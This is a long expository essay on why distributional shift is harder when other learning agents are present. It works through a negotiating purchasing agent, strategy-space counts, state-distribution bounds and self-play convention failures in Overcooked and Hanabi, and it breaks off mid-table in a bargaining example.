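# Why distributional shift gets harder when other learning agents are present

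## What distributional shift is and what other agents add to it

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system is trained on and those it encounters in deployment. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that both come from the same probability distribution, which makes good test results evidence of good results later. When the distributions differ, that inference fails, and a system that passed every test may perform badly in deployment even if its code has no faults.

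AI safety researchers have long counted distributional shift among their basic problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple test for it, in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent learns on one map and then faces another where the bridge across the lava is one cell higher or lower. An agent that has only memorised its route walks into the lava. The paper has a separate test for robustness to adversaries, and it leaves out multi-agent problems because they were harder to specify as grid worlds. Later writers have connected these topics, arguing that other agents, especially those that learn, are a source of distributional shift and make it harder to handle.

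### One agent in a fixed world

The standard model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action a in the current state s, the world moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a), and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The function P, called the dynamics, represents everything about how the world works. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a|s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts π until the expected total reward is high.

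Together these pieces settle what the agent experiences. If p₀ gives the probability of each starting state, a run of events s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ has the probability

p₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁)

and this distribution over runs can differ between training and deployment. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break a single step of the process into its parts and find five places where a shift can start: the initial state, the way the agent observes the world, the way hardware or software carries out its policy, the dynamics, and the reward. They do not count it as a shift when an agent visits new states only because learning has changed its own policy.

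### A purchasing agent and its sellers

Suppose a company buys supplies through a program that haggles with sellers' programs. Its developers trained it in simulated negotiations, and it now deals with sellers' agents that other firms built. This purchasing agent is the focal agent, the system whose robustness is in question. Each seller's agent is a co-player, meaning any other agent whose actions affect what the focal agent observes or gains. Co-players can be allies or opponents. Haggling is a mixed-motive setting, between cooperation and competition, because both sides want a sale but disagree about the price.

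A Markov game extends the single-agent model to multiple agents. Each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on all their actions. With one buyer and one seller, the dynamics become P(s'|s,a,b), where a is the buyer's action and b is the seller's.

The buyer controls a and has no say over b. From its side of the table, the seller's move is one more thing that happens. If the seller's agent follows a policy μ(b|s), the buyer faces the dynamics

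P_μ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b μ(b|s) P(s'|s,a,b)

This is the sum, over every move the seller might make, of the probability of that move times the probability that s' follows from it. Averaging the reward in the same way gives a model with the same form as a single-agent environment. The P inside the sum describes the marketplace's rules: how bids arrive, when a contract binds, and how long delivery takes. P_μ combines those rules with the seller's behavior, and the buyer observes only the combination. A change in μ therefore changes the dynamics the buyer faces, even if the marketplace's rules stay the same.

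An example with invented numbers shows how much another agent's behaviour can matter. Suppose a crate of parts is worth €110 to a buyer, who can make one bid of either €80 or €95. If the seller refuses, the talks end. Sellers in training accepted €80 seven times in ten and €95 nine times in ten. The low bid then has an expected gain of 0.7 × 30 = €21 and the high bid 0.9 × 15 = €13.50, so the buyer learns to bid low. In deployment it meets a seller's agent that accepts €80 only one time in ten but €95 as often as before. The goods and the rules are the same, but the buyer's trained policy now has an expected gain of €3, less than a quarter of the €13.50 it would get by bidding high.

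The averaging step is standard. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it for any number of co-players who choose independently, by multiplying their policies together, and notes that one agent's transition probabilities can keep changing while the underlying environment stays fixed. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use the same step to make tests by keeping the physical part of a game (the "substrate") and swapping in a background population of co-players that the focal agents never met in training. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that an agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy and the environment stay the same, because the other agents have updated their policies.

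The formula makes two simplifications. First, it assumes the seller's move depends only on the current state, so it covers a seller with a memory only if s includes whatever that seller remembers. Second, it leaves out the limits on what the buyer can see. A buyer does not normally know the seller's lowest acceptable price or the seller's policy, and two sellers with very different policies may open with the same message. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent in this position can try to learn the others' policies, or it can treat the others as unexplained noise in its environment and use single-agent methods.

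### Weather, strangers, rules and learners

In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, a forum post for machine-learning researchers, Akbir Khan imagines getting wet in a playground and having to work out whether the cause is rain or a new child with a water gun. The cause matters because the child, unlike the rain, may listen to reason. The purchasing agent can meet both kinds of surprise, and the kind caused by other agents comes in several degrees.

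In the simplest form of distributional shift, the change does not depend on what any agent does. For example, a storm closes a port and the price of freight doubles. The change may be large and unforeseen, but the storm takes the same course whatever an agent bids.

Next, the buyer meets a seller's agent that lowers its asking price by two per cent every round, whatever the buyer does. All the sellers in training held firm until the last round, so this policy is unfamiliar, but it is fixed. Once the buyer or its developers have worked out the pattern, they can keep relying on it.

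Another seller's agent matches the buyer's concessions. When the buyer raises its offer by five euros, the agent lowers its price by five, and when the buyer doesn't move, neither does the agent. This is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that copies the other player's previous move. The offers the purchasing agent receives now depend on its own behavior, so a stubborn buyer and a generous one will get different offers from the same seller. But the seller's rule never changes, so P_μ is constant as long as s includes the buyer's last concession.

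In the remaining case, the seller's agent learns. A learning agent's behaviour changes with experience. Its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training sets) can be updated, new material can enter the context it reads before acting, or its developer can replace it with a better version. Suppose the seller's agent keeps records of its dealings with this buyer, and they show that the buyer always raises its bid in the final round. The seller's agent begins to refuse every bid before that round. If μₖ is its policy in negotiation k, then μₖ₊₁ depends on μₖ and on what the buyer did in negotiation k. The dynamics the buyer faces therefore change from one negotiation to the next, partly because of the buyer's own actions. This is an endogenous shift, a change in the deployment distribution caused by other agents' responses to the deployed system.

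*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the language of dynamical systems to distinguish fixed agents from learning agents. In both cases, actions and states vary over time, but the strategies that govern them vary only if the agents learn. Learning algorithms, and settings such as the learning rate, then govern how the strategies change.

The border between a reactive rule and a learner is less sharp than this suggests. One room in the grid worlds of Leike and colleagues contains a "foe", a program that uses the agent's past choices to predict which of two boxes it will open next, then puts the reward in the other one. The foe's prediction formula never changes, but its behaviour changes with the choices it records. If the state included that whole record, the foe could be called a fixed rule. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) takes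 a similar approach, modelling the opponent as a response function of every policy the learner has used so far, including the current one. This relabelling helps the purchasing agent little, because it cannot see the seller's records, and they grow with every deal. By the definition above, the foe and the record-keeping seller are learning agents.

Whether an environment adapts to the learner affects what counts as good behaviour, even in the simpler multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines. The payouts may come from fixed probability distributions, or an adversary may have set them all before play began. In both settings, one can score the gambler by regret, the shortfall compared with playing the best single machine throughout. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that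 this measure no longer works if the adversary adapts to the gambler's choices during play, because the best choice may differ from step to step.

### Change before deployment and change during it

A difference between training and deployment is easily confused with non-stationarity, in which the agent's world keeps changing while the agent is in it. Wibowo and colleagues treat the two as separate regimes and add a third in which both occur.

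They count a change as a shift only if the process that generates events has changed, which is stricter than requiring that events look different. Obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule present the agent with a new scene each time without any shift, but a shift occurs if they start moving two cells. Similarly, a seller that always discounts on Fridays is part of a stable world for a buyer that knows what day it is, but that world changes if the seller stops offering the discount.

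The purchasing agent may therefore start out among sellers unlike those in its simulator. This is shift between training and deployment, and it would exist even if those sellers never changed again. Or the sellers may resemble the simulated ones at first but change their tactics in the third week, which is non-stationarity during deployment. Learning sellers can easily produce both, because they have already adapted to other buyers when the agent meets them and then keep adapting to the agent.

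Much of the literature on non-stationarity concerns training several agents together rather than what happens after deployment. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One player comes to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first changes its play in response, and the cycle may never end. Methods built for a single learner assume that transitions and rewards stay fixed, and may adapt too slowly when they change. After deployment, the adaptation can be one-sided. If the purchasing agent's developers freeze its policy, the sellers adapt to it, and the buyer's results change even though its policy does not. If the buyer keeps learning too, both sides keep adapting to each other, as they do in training.

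Wibowo and colleagues observe that how to classify a change in a co-player also depends on the point of view. From the buyer's point of view, a seller's new tactics change the dynamics. In a joint description of the whole market, the dynamics P(s'|s,a,b) stay the same and the seller's policy changes. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is the relevant one for asking whether a particular system will keep working.

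### The claim and its premises

Khan wrote the post as a "semi-adversarial collaboration" with Robert Kirk, who supplied the criticism. Khan assumes a future in which many organisations deploy competing AI systems of similar ability that keep learning in the real world, and argues that problems remain even if each system individually does what its makers want. One is robustness to distributional shift, an old problem that becomes worse in this setting. Robustness gets harder as the space of inputs grows, and the real world is full of "weird entangled agents" whose actions depend on their current policies as well as on what they observe. Khan argues that developers who treat their system as the only agent assume that the states generated for training truly represent the world. Khan considers this dangerous because agents and environments can fall into feedback loops that are hard to simulate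 in advance, and because deployment may involve agents never seen in training, including more capable ones.

Hammond and 43 co-authors, including Khan, make the same connection in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They call the actions and adaptations of other agents a key source of distributional shift, which single-agent approaches ignore or at best model as external. They argue that generalisation is especially hard because other agents can behave in so many different ways, and that AI agents and their designers will have incentives to keep adapting to one another. In their example, which is similar to the purchasing agent, developers train a negotiating agent against counterparts whose tactics vary too little, and it enters high-stakes talks catastrophically overconfident. They worry most about mixed-motive settings. Agents with a common goal mainly need to settle on the same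 convention, and a shared language may be enough for that, but agents with partly opposed interests also depend on their beliefs about which terms the others will find acceptable.

Jaques restates the problem for large language models in *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, a recent talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Jaques argues that safety training treats the user as a static environment, although users change and respond to the model as best they can.

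The argument behind these statements has five premises:

1. Co-player behaviour is part of the input. What the focal agent observes, and what its actions lead to, depends on the other agents' policies as well as on the physical world.
2. The space of possible co-player behaviours is large, so a developer who wants to check a system has to search combinations of world states and behaviours.
3. That space contains behaviour absent from training, such as the tactics of sellers' agents that did not exist when the purchasing agent was in its simulator.
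4. Co-player behaviour changes in response to the system.
5. Developers cannot adequately simulate it beforehand.

The conclusion is that a system is harder to make robust to distributional shift when its deployment environment contains other learning agents. Khan uses "harder" in two senses. First, the space to search is larger. Second, a realistic test must also include plausible behaviour from other AI systems of about the same ability, and producing that behaviour is a different kind of task from producing new physical situations.

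Only the premise about response explicitly involves learning. In a market of strangers whose behaviour never changed, that behaviour would still be part of the buyer's input, and the buyer could still face many different tactics that were absent from its training. Even the premise about response has a weak reading that requires no learning, since a seller who matches concessions responds to the buyer at every step. On the strong reading, the buyer's actions change the seller's policy itself. The premise about simulation matters most in practice, because developers who could reproduce their system's future co-players, including how those co-players would learn from it, could train and test against them before release.

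## How much co-players enlarge the space of inputs

Akbir Khan writes that the space of co-player behaviours "seems very large", especially if the co-players pursue different goals. Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent settings "strictly more complex" than single-agent ones. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the space of behaviours for a small game, but it is harder to determine how much of that space matters to a deployed system.

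### Counting strategies

Suppose the purchasing agent meets one seller's agent for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, both simultaneously choose to concede or hold firm. A deterministic strategy for the seller's agent specifies one move for every history it could face. In a one-round game there is no history, so there are two strategies. Before the second round there are four possible histories, because each agent may have made either of two moves. A two-round strategy therefore specifies five moves, one for the first round and one for each of the four histories, so there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies.

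In general, 4^(t−1) histories can precede round t. A plan for T rounds has

1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(T−1) = (4^T − 1)/3

entries, and the number of strategies is 2^((4^T−1)/3). That gives about 2.1 million strategies for three rounds and about 3.9 × 10²⁵ for four. A developer who tested a billion of them every second would need more than a billion years to finish the four-round list. Strategies that randomise between moves are not in the count, and there are infinitely many of those.

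Limiting the seller's memory to a few rounds can still leave a very large number of possible strategies. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of games among many interacting players, gives the number of strategies as Q^(Q^(NM)) for N players with Q actions each and a memory of M rounds. With two players and two actions, there are 16 strategies for a memory of one round, 65,536 for two rounds and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for three.

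Each additional co-player has its own plan, so the counts multiply, and it also gives the other co-players more history to react to. With two sellers in the two-round game, the first round can end in eight ways. Each seller's plan then has nine entries and 512 possible versions, so the pair has 512² = 262,144 combinations, compared with 32 for a single seller. With three sellers, there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. Any of these combinations can occur with the port open or closed, so each physical variation multiplies the total again.

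### How small departures add up

A co-player can also cause trouble even if it rarely departs from what it did in training. Suppose that at each step, each seller's agent has a 1% chance of doing something it would not have done in the simulator, and that these departures are independent. Over ten steps with one seller, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With ten sellers, each as predictable as the first, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%.

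One departure may lead to a state that the buyer rarely saw in training, and everything afterwards then follows from that state. To measure the effect, let

d(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

be the discounted frequency of state s, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. If a run has a probability of 1−γ of stopping at each state it visits, d(s) is the probability that it stops in s. With γ = 0.9 a run visits ten states on average. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

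Now keep the buyer's policy fixed and change only the sellers. Let δ be the largest change, over all states, in the sellers' joint action probabilities, measured in total variation. A bound on the shift in state frequencies follows in three steps:

1. From any given state, the distributions of the next state differ by at most δ, because the market's rules treat the same joint action in the same way as before.
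2. Running the market forward cannot widen a gap that already exists, so each step adds at most δ. After t steps the gap is at most tδ.
3. Weighting the steps by their discounts gives (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t · tδ = γδ/(1−γ).

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a paper on training agents under safety constraints, proves a closely related bound for a change in the agent's own policy, and the same algebra works when the co-players' policies change instead. δ is the largest change in any state, but the paper's bound uses the average change over the states that occur, so a change in a state that never arises adds nothing to that bound.

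With γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 9. If one seller's action probabilities change by 0.01, the state frequencies can shift by at most 0.09. If ten sellers act independently and each one's action probabilities change by 0.01, their joint probabilities can change by up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, so the state frequencies can shift by at most 0.86.

These are upper bounds, and the true shift may be far smaller. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this kind of reasoning overcounts. It adds another δ of mismatched probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. They instead track the share of probability that still matches. At least a fraction 1−δ of that share survives each step, so the gap after t steps is at most 1 − (1−δ)^t, and discounting gives a bound of γδ/(1−γ+γδ). For ten sellers, this lowers the bound from 0.86 to 0.46.

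| Sellers | Largest joint change, δ | Chance of a departure in ten steps | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 9.6% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 39.5% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 63.4% | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 86.6% | 1.64 (no information) | 0.62 |

Lobel and Parr's own theorem bounds the error in an agent's expected reward when its model of the world is wrong. If the rewards themselves are unchanged and lie between 0 and 1, the error per step has the same bound as the shift in state frequencies. They prove that no smaller bound holds in general, using a two-state world where the first departure moves the agent permanently from a state with reward 1 to one with reward 0. A market resembles this world if one broken deal gets the buyer blacklisted for good. If every negotiation starts afresh, the real shift will be well below the bound.

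The figures for several sellers also assume that the sellers depart independently. If all ten ran on the same model and always departed together, δ would be 0.01 again, as with one seller, but the buyer would face ten altered sellers at once.

A developer who trains all the agents can limit δ directly. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021), a paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning, measures instability during training by how far the other agents' joint policy moves between updates, and limits that movement for the whole group. The purchasing agent's developers have no such control over other firms' sellers.

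### How many of the differences matter

The raw count exaggerates the difficulty, because many strategies differ only in what they prescribe for situations that never arise. A seller's agent that always opens by holding firm doesn't need instructions for what to do after opening with a concession. If we count strategies that differ only in this way as one, each strategy has to specify a response only to the buyer's past moves, which leaves 2^(2^T−1) strategies. For four rounds, the total drops from 3.9 × 10²⁵ to 32,768.

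A computer can handle that many strategies. *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) counts the same number for players that remember their opponent's last three moves. Pairing each strategy with itself and every other takes about 537 million games. Remembering one more move would make the tournament infeasible, since the paper estimates that it would need more than an exabyte of memory. The merged count for a ten-round game is still about 10³⁰⁸. Merging also assumes that agents never make mistakes, because an agent that concedes by accident needs the discarded instructions.

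The space shrinks much more if we count only the differences between co-players that should change what the focal agent does. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, put two co-player policies in the same class if exactly the same responses are optimal against both. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road others use but can ignore their destinations.

In the example of the €110 crate, an accepted bid of €80 earns the buyer twice as much as an accepted bid of €95, so bidding low is better whenever the seller is more than half as likely to accept €80 as to accept €95. The infinitely many possible sellers therefore fall into two classes, those for whom the low bid is better and those for whom the high bid is, apart from borderline cases where both are equally good. If the chance of the low bid being accepted had fallen from 0.7 to 0.5, the buyer would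 have earned less, but bidding low would still have been right. Because it fell to 0.1, the seller moved into the other class and the trained policy of bidding low became a mistake.

Lauffer and colleagues computed such classes for small versions of Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one layout, the cooks had to put an onion in the pot exactly one step after a tomato, and there were two classes, depending on which cook fetched which ingredient. A second layout also had two, depending on which cook first occupied a useful central square. A third, in which the cooks had to get around each other on a ring-shaped path, had only one, so a cook could play optimally without knowing anything about its partner in advance.

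These numbers are low because each cook can see the other and adjust. When the researchers changed the first layout so that the pot blocked the cooks' view, the number of classes rose from two to six, because the cooks also had to agree beforehand on one of three moments for the tomato. For the purchasing agent, this suggests that hidden information and simultaneous decisions enlarge the effective space more than the variety of sellers does.

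The Overcooked games lasted only 7 to 11 steps, the players had identical interests, and the computation covered only partners that played well. A safety test would also need to include incompetent, faulty or hostile partners.

Training experiments in Overcooked also suggest that a few well-chosen partners help a lot. In *PopGen* (2026), performance with new partners rose by 34% when the training pool gained its fourth distinct member. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, includes a method for finding the smallest set of teammates that covers the rest. Variety alone is a poor guide to coverage, since Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind* that training with their most behaviourally diverse population led to worse coordination with unfamiliar partners.

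People also use few of the strategies open to them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had experimental subjects specify their strategies and found that three simple ones made up the majority: always defecting, tit-for-tat, and "grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

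AI players may be just as concentrated in a few strategies. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) set people against AI in the same game. The AI players stated tit-for-tat as their strategy about 51% of the time in both versions of the experiment. They stated some identifiable rule 98% of the time in one version and 80% in the other, whereas most of the people stated no identifiable strategy. Stated strategies are weaker evidence than actual play, but a buyer facing such agents would have a short list of types to prepare for.

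Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the ways people, institutions and other AI systems adjust to a deployed system are "wide but structured", and that developers can foresee the kinds of adjustment even when the details are uncertain.

### When the types are unknown

A short list of co-player types helps a developer only if the developer knows what is on it, and sampling strategies at random will not reveal that. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023), a study of repeated games, notes that strategies with long memories are so numerous that a naive random draw would never produce tit-for-tat or always defecting. The study had to change its sampling scheme for these strategies to appear. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) argues that preparing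 for new partners requires both a diverse pool of partners and a prior distribution over them, and that researchers often neglect the prior.

An accurate list may also go out of date. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that language models' cooperative behaviour differs between providers and between model generations. A developer who had classified the agents sellers use this year would have to recheck the classification whenever an agent's maker switched models.

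Learning opponents' types while playing against them can be extremely slow. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) study a learner that sees its opponent's moves but not the policy behind them. In one of their constructions, each episode lasts H steps, and the opponent picks at random from H simple, memoryless policies that the learner does not know. The learner's regret, its shortfall against the best fixed policy, still grows roughly in proportion to the number of episodes until about 2^H episodes have passed. If each episode is a 20-step negotiation, that is about a million negotiations.

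A single opponent that never changes its policy can be just as hard to learn if the policy depends on the whole history. The opponent can use information from early moves in later ones, and the learner cannot see what information it is using. Liu and colleagues prove this by showing that such an opponent can reproduce any environment with hidden states, some of which were already known to be exponentially hard to learn.

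If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret against the best memoryless policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, even if the opponent's policies depend on the full history. If the learner has to match the best history-dependent policy, the guarantee also depends on how many policies the opponent uses, so it now helps if the opponent uses only a few. But the computation can be intractable even when the learner knows the game and the short list of policies. These are worst-case results about specially built games, and ordinary sellers may be much easier to learn.

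Similarity between situations can help a learner more than having only a few situations to learn. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* considers opponents that respond to the learner's recent policies by a fixed rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), which continues this work, explains that a learner can find out how such an opponent responds to a policy by keeping that policy fixed. If the opponent remembers m episodes, its behaviour settles after m episodes of the same policy. But the learner may have a vast number of policies to try, for example 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, with two actions, ten states and five steps. In the worst case, what it learns about one policy reveals nothing about the others. The earlier paper proves that efficient learning becomes possible if the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, because trying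 one policy then gives the learner information about those similar to it.

### Sample requirements and the number of agents

Learning can also require more experience as the number of agents grows. Theorists call this difficulty the curse of multiple agents, and it comes from joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions in every state. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) traces the problem to algorithms that estimate either the full model of the game or each agent's value for every joint action, because the number of parameters in both grows exponentially with the number of agents.

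Whether the curse is avoidable depends on the goal. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, cite proofs that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players, even in single-round games with two actions per player. They then consider a weaker standard, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players follow a joint plan that may use shared randomness and no player can gain by switching alone to a different policy. Their algorithm for this standard needs on the order of H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any one player has (5 for the ten agents above), and ε is the permitted error. The bound depends on A rather than the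 number of joint actions because each player learns how good a state is from its own experience, without building a table of joint actions.

Recent work extends this to robust Markov games, in which each player prepares for the worst case over a range of possible dynamics. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) gives the first algorithms that avoid the exponential growth when the number of states is very large or infinite, using a simplified linear description of the game. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) avoids it in games with finitely many states and a simulator that the learner can query. The number of samples this method needs grows with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times in Song and colleagues'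 result.

The number of agents in a market may overstate how many matter to any one of them. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the joint space of observations and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, but that interactions in large populations tend to become sparser and more local. A buyer in a market of a thousand sellers might negotiate with only three at a time, although the others can still affect the buyer through prices.

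None of the equilibrium algorithms solves the purchasing agent's problem. Song and colleagues' method runs the same learning procedure for every player and produces a joint plan for all of them, but the purchasing agent's developers control only the buyer and cannot make the sellers follow the plan. The robust versions are designed for changes in the market's rules, P(s'|s,a,b), but a seller with new tactics changes μ.

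## Co-players with fixed but unfamiliar behaviour

A co-player that doesn't learn can still be new to the focal agent, like the seller's agent that lowers its price by two per cent every round. This is the simplest way for other agents to cause distributional shift, and it alone can make a capable agent fail.

### Conventions from self-play

Developers who have no co-players to train an agent with often use self-play, in which the agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. This works very well in games like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that each copy in such a game gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so training keeps exposing and repairing them. In a cooperative game, the copies share one reward, and exploiting a partner's weakness would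 lower it. The copies therefore learn to avoid each other's weaknesses, which remain in the finished agent.

One such weakness is dependence on an arbitrary convention. In the two-player kitchen game Overcooked, it can develop like this:

1. At first both copies move almost at random. By luck, they get past each other slightly more often when both go clockwise around the kitchen.
2. Training strengthens whatever came before a reward, so both copies go clockwise more often.
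3. Soon they hardly ever meet head-on, and training no longer supplies examples of a partner coming the other way.
4. The finished agent does very well with its copy. Going counterclockwise would have worked equally well, and another training run might have ended there.
5. The agent now meets a partner that goes counterclockwise. Each cook waits for the other to step aside, and almost no soup leaves the kitchen.

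Lauffer and colleagues found this failure in an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that moved counterclockwise. The kitchen and the rules were the same, so the whole loss came from the change of partner. The researchers had searched for a partner with which the agent would do badly, so 4.6 is closer to a worst case than to the result with a typical stranger.

They also paired agents from separate training runs. In two simple kitchens, self-play agents often settled on the same habits and worked well together, but many scored close to zero with agents trained by other methods. In one of these kitchens, where one cook must pass ingredients to the other, even two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible, although the groups differed only in how strongly training had rewarded random moves. In two more complicated kitchens, self-play agents did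 badly even with other self-play agents.

A policy that suits many partners can exist even in a game where self-play fails to find one. In the kitchen where the self-play agent's score fell from 240 to 4.6, a newer training method produced two agents that scored 240 both with their own copies and with each other.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends more heavily on conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. Suppose one pair of copies learns to use "this card is red" as a signal to play the newest card, while another pair learns to use it as a signal to discard that card. Both pairs score well. But a player that moves from the second pair to the first will discard cards its new partner wanted it to play, and it could not have predicted this from the rules.

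Training affects how serious the problem becomes. In small versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, Lauffer and colleagues found that self-play agents from different runs cooperated better when training had rewarded more random play. This surprised them, given earlier work on the full game. They suggest that the small game, or their agents' lack of memory, left less room for specialised strategies.

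The purchasing agent could pick up a convention in the same way. Suppose its developers trained it by self-play, with one copy buying and another selling, and the copies learned to treat a repeated offer as final. The copy that hears it either accepts or leaves, which saves time for both. Then the agent meets a seller's program that repeats its last offer every minute as a reminder. The agent takes the reminder as a final offer and leaves a negotiation that the people on both sides wanted to finish.

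### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Researchers study cooperation with strangers as two problems. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must work with teammates it did not train with, without being able to agree on a plan beforehand. The teammates can come from anywhere, so the agent usually has to work out what kind they are from their behaviour. In zero-shot coordination, agents from separate training runs must succeed the first time they meet. Here the designers of both agents can look for a training method that leads separate runs to compatible policies.

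Two games in Leibo and colleagues' Melting Pot show when a designer can predict a stranger's choice. In the first, players gain only if they choose the same colour, and all three colours are equally good. If two groups train separately and each settles on a colour at random, they will match only a third of the time. In the second game, the colours have different values, which makes one the obvious choice, and a designer can expect a stranger to choose it too.

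Other-play, a 2020 method, applies this idea to training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) describe it as making an agent indifferent to symmetries of the game, such as which of two equivalent colours has which name. This removes conventions that a stranger could not guess. They object that the resulting policy may not be the best one for a particular partner. A driver who treats left and right as interchangeable has no arbitrary habits, but still needs to keep left in a country where everyone else does.

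### Testing partners that share a goal

Before 2021, researchers mostly judged cooperative agents by their average reward. Knott and colleagues argued that an average hides rare failures, which will occur once an agent has enough users. Testing agents with real people would have needed a huge sample to give a clear result, because human behaviour varied so much. Knott and colleagues instead adopted unit tests, which programmers use to check that software handles particular awkward inputs correctly.

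Their suite for Overcooked covers ten kinds of situation in three categories. In tests of robustness to states, the right move doesn't depend on the partner. If a finished soup is standing on a counter, the agent should deliver it. In tests of robustness to agents, the right move depends on how the partner behaves, so the agent should get out of the way when a stubborn partner carrying soup keeps walking towards it. The last category also requires memory. A partner may have left the keyboard, which the agent can discover only by noticing that the partner hasn't moved for some time. The researchers ran each test 50 times and counted the successes.

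None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on states, 95% on agents and 75% on the tests with memory, so the tests were passable. Because this program had almost no memory, its 75% suggests that an agent can pass many of the memory tests by behaving sensibly in general, without recognising what kind of partner it has.

The test results also differed from the average reward. When the researchers started training games from positions that had occurred in games between people, test scores rose, but average reward with 20 unfamiliar partner models stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful.

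The suite leaves out situations in which the correct move was ambiguous, such as when the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on its partner's style. The researchers found few such situations, but conventions matter most in them. The partners in the tests also follow short scripts and share the agent's goal.

The purchasing agent's developers could write similar tests for a seller who stops replying or sends the same offer twice. Most people would agree on how a sensible buyer should respond in these cases, but they would agree less easily on what price the buyer should accept.

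### Why negotiation is harder than coordination

Hammond and colleagues argue that mixed-motive settings are especially difficult, drawing on *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers developers who train their agents separately and then deploy them to interact. If the agents share a goal, several conventions may be equally good for both developers. In a bargaining problem, several agreements would benefit both sides, but each side prefers a different one.

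Sometimes a neutral solution exists. Suppose two players must agree on one of two concerts, and each prefers a different one. Going together is worth 3 to the player who gets their favourite and 2 to the other. If they can both see the same coin, tossing it to decide gives them the same expected reward and is the fair choice by any impartial standard.

Stastny and colleagues then make the game asymmetric. Both players attending the first concert now gives them 4 and 1, and both attending the second gives them 2 each. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. The results of three possible agreements are:

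| Agreement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Smaller share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First concert | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second concert | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a coin (expected) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

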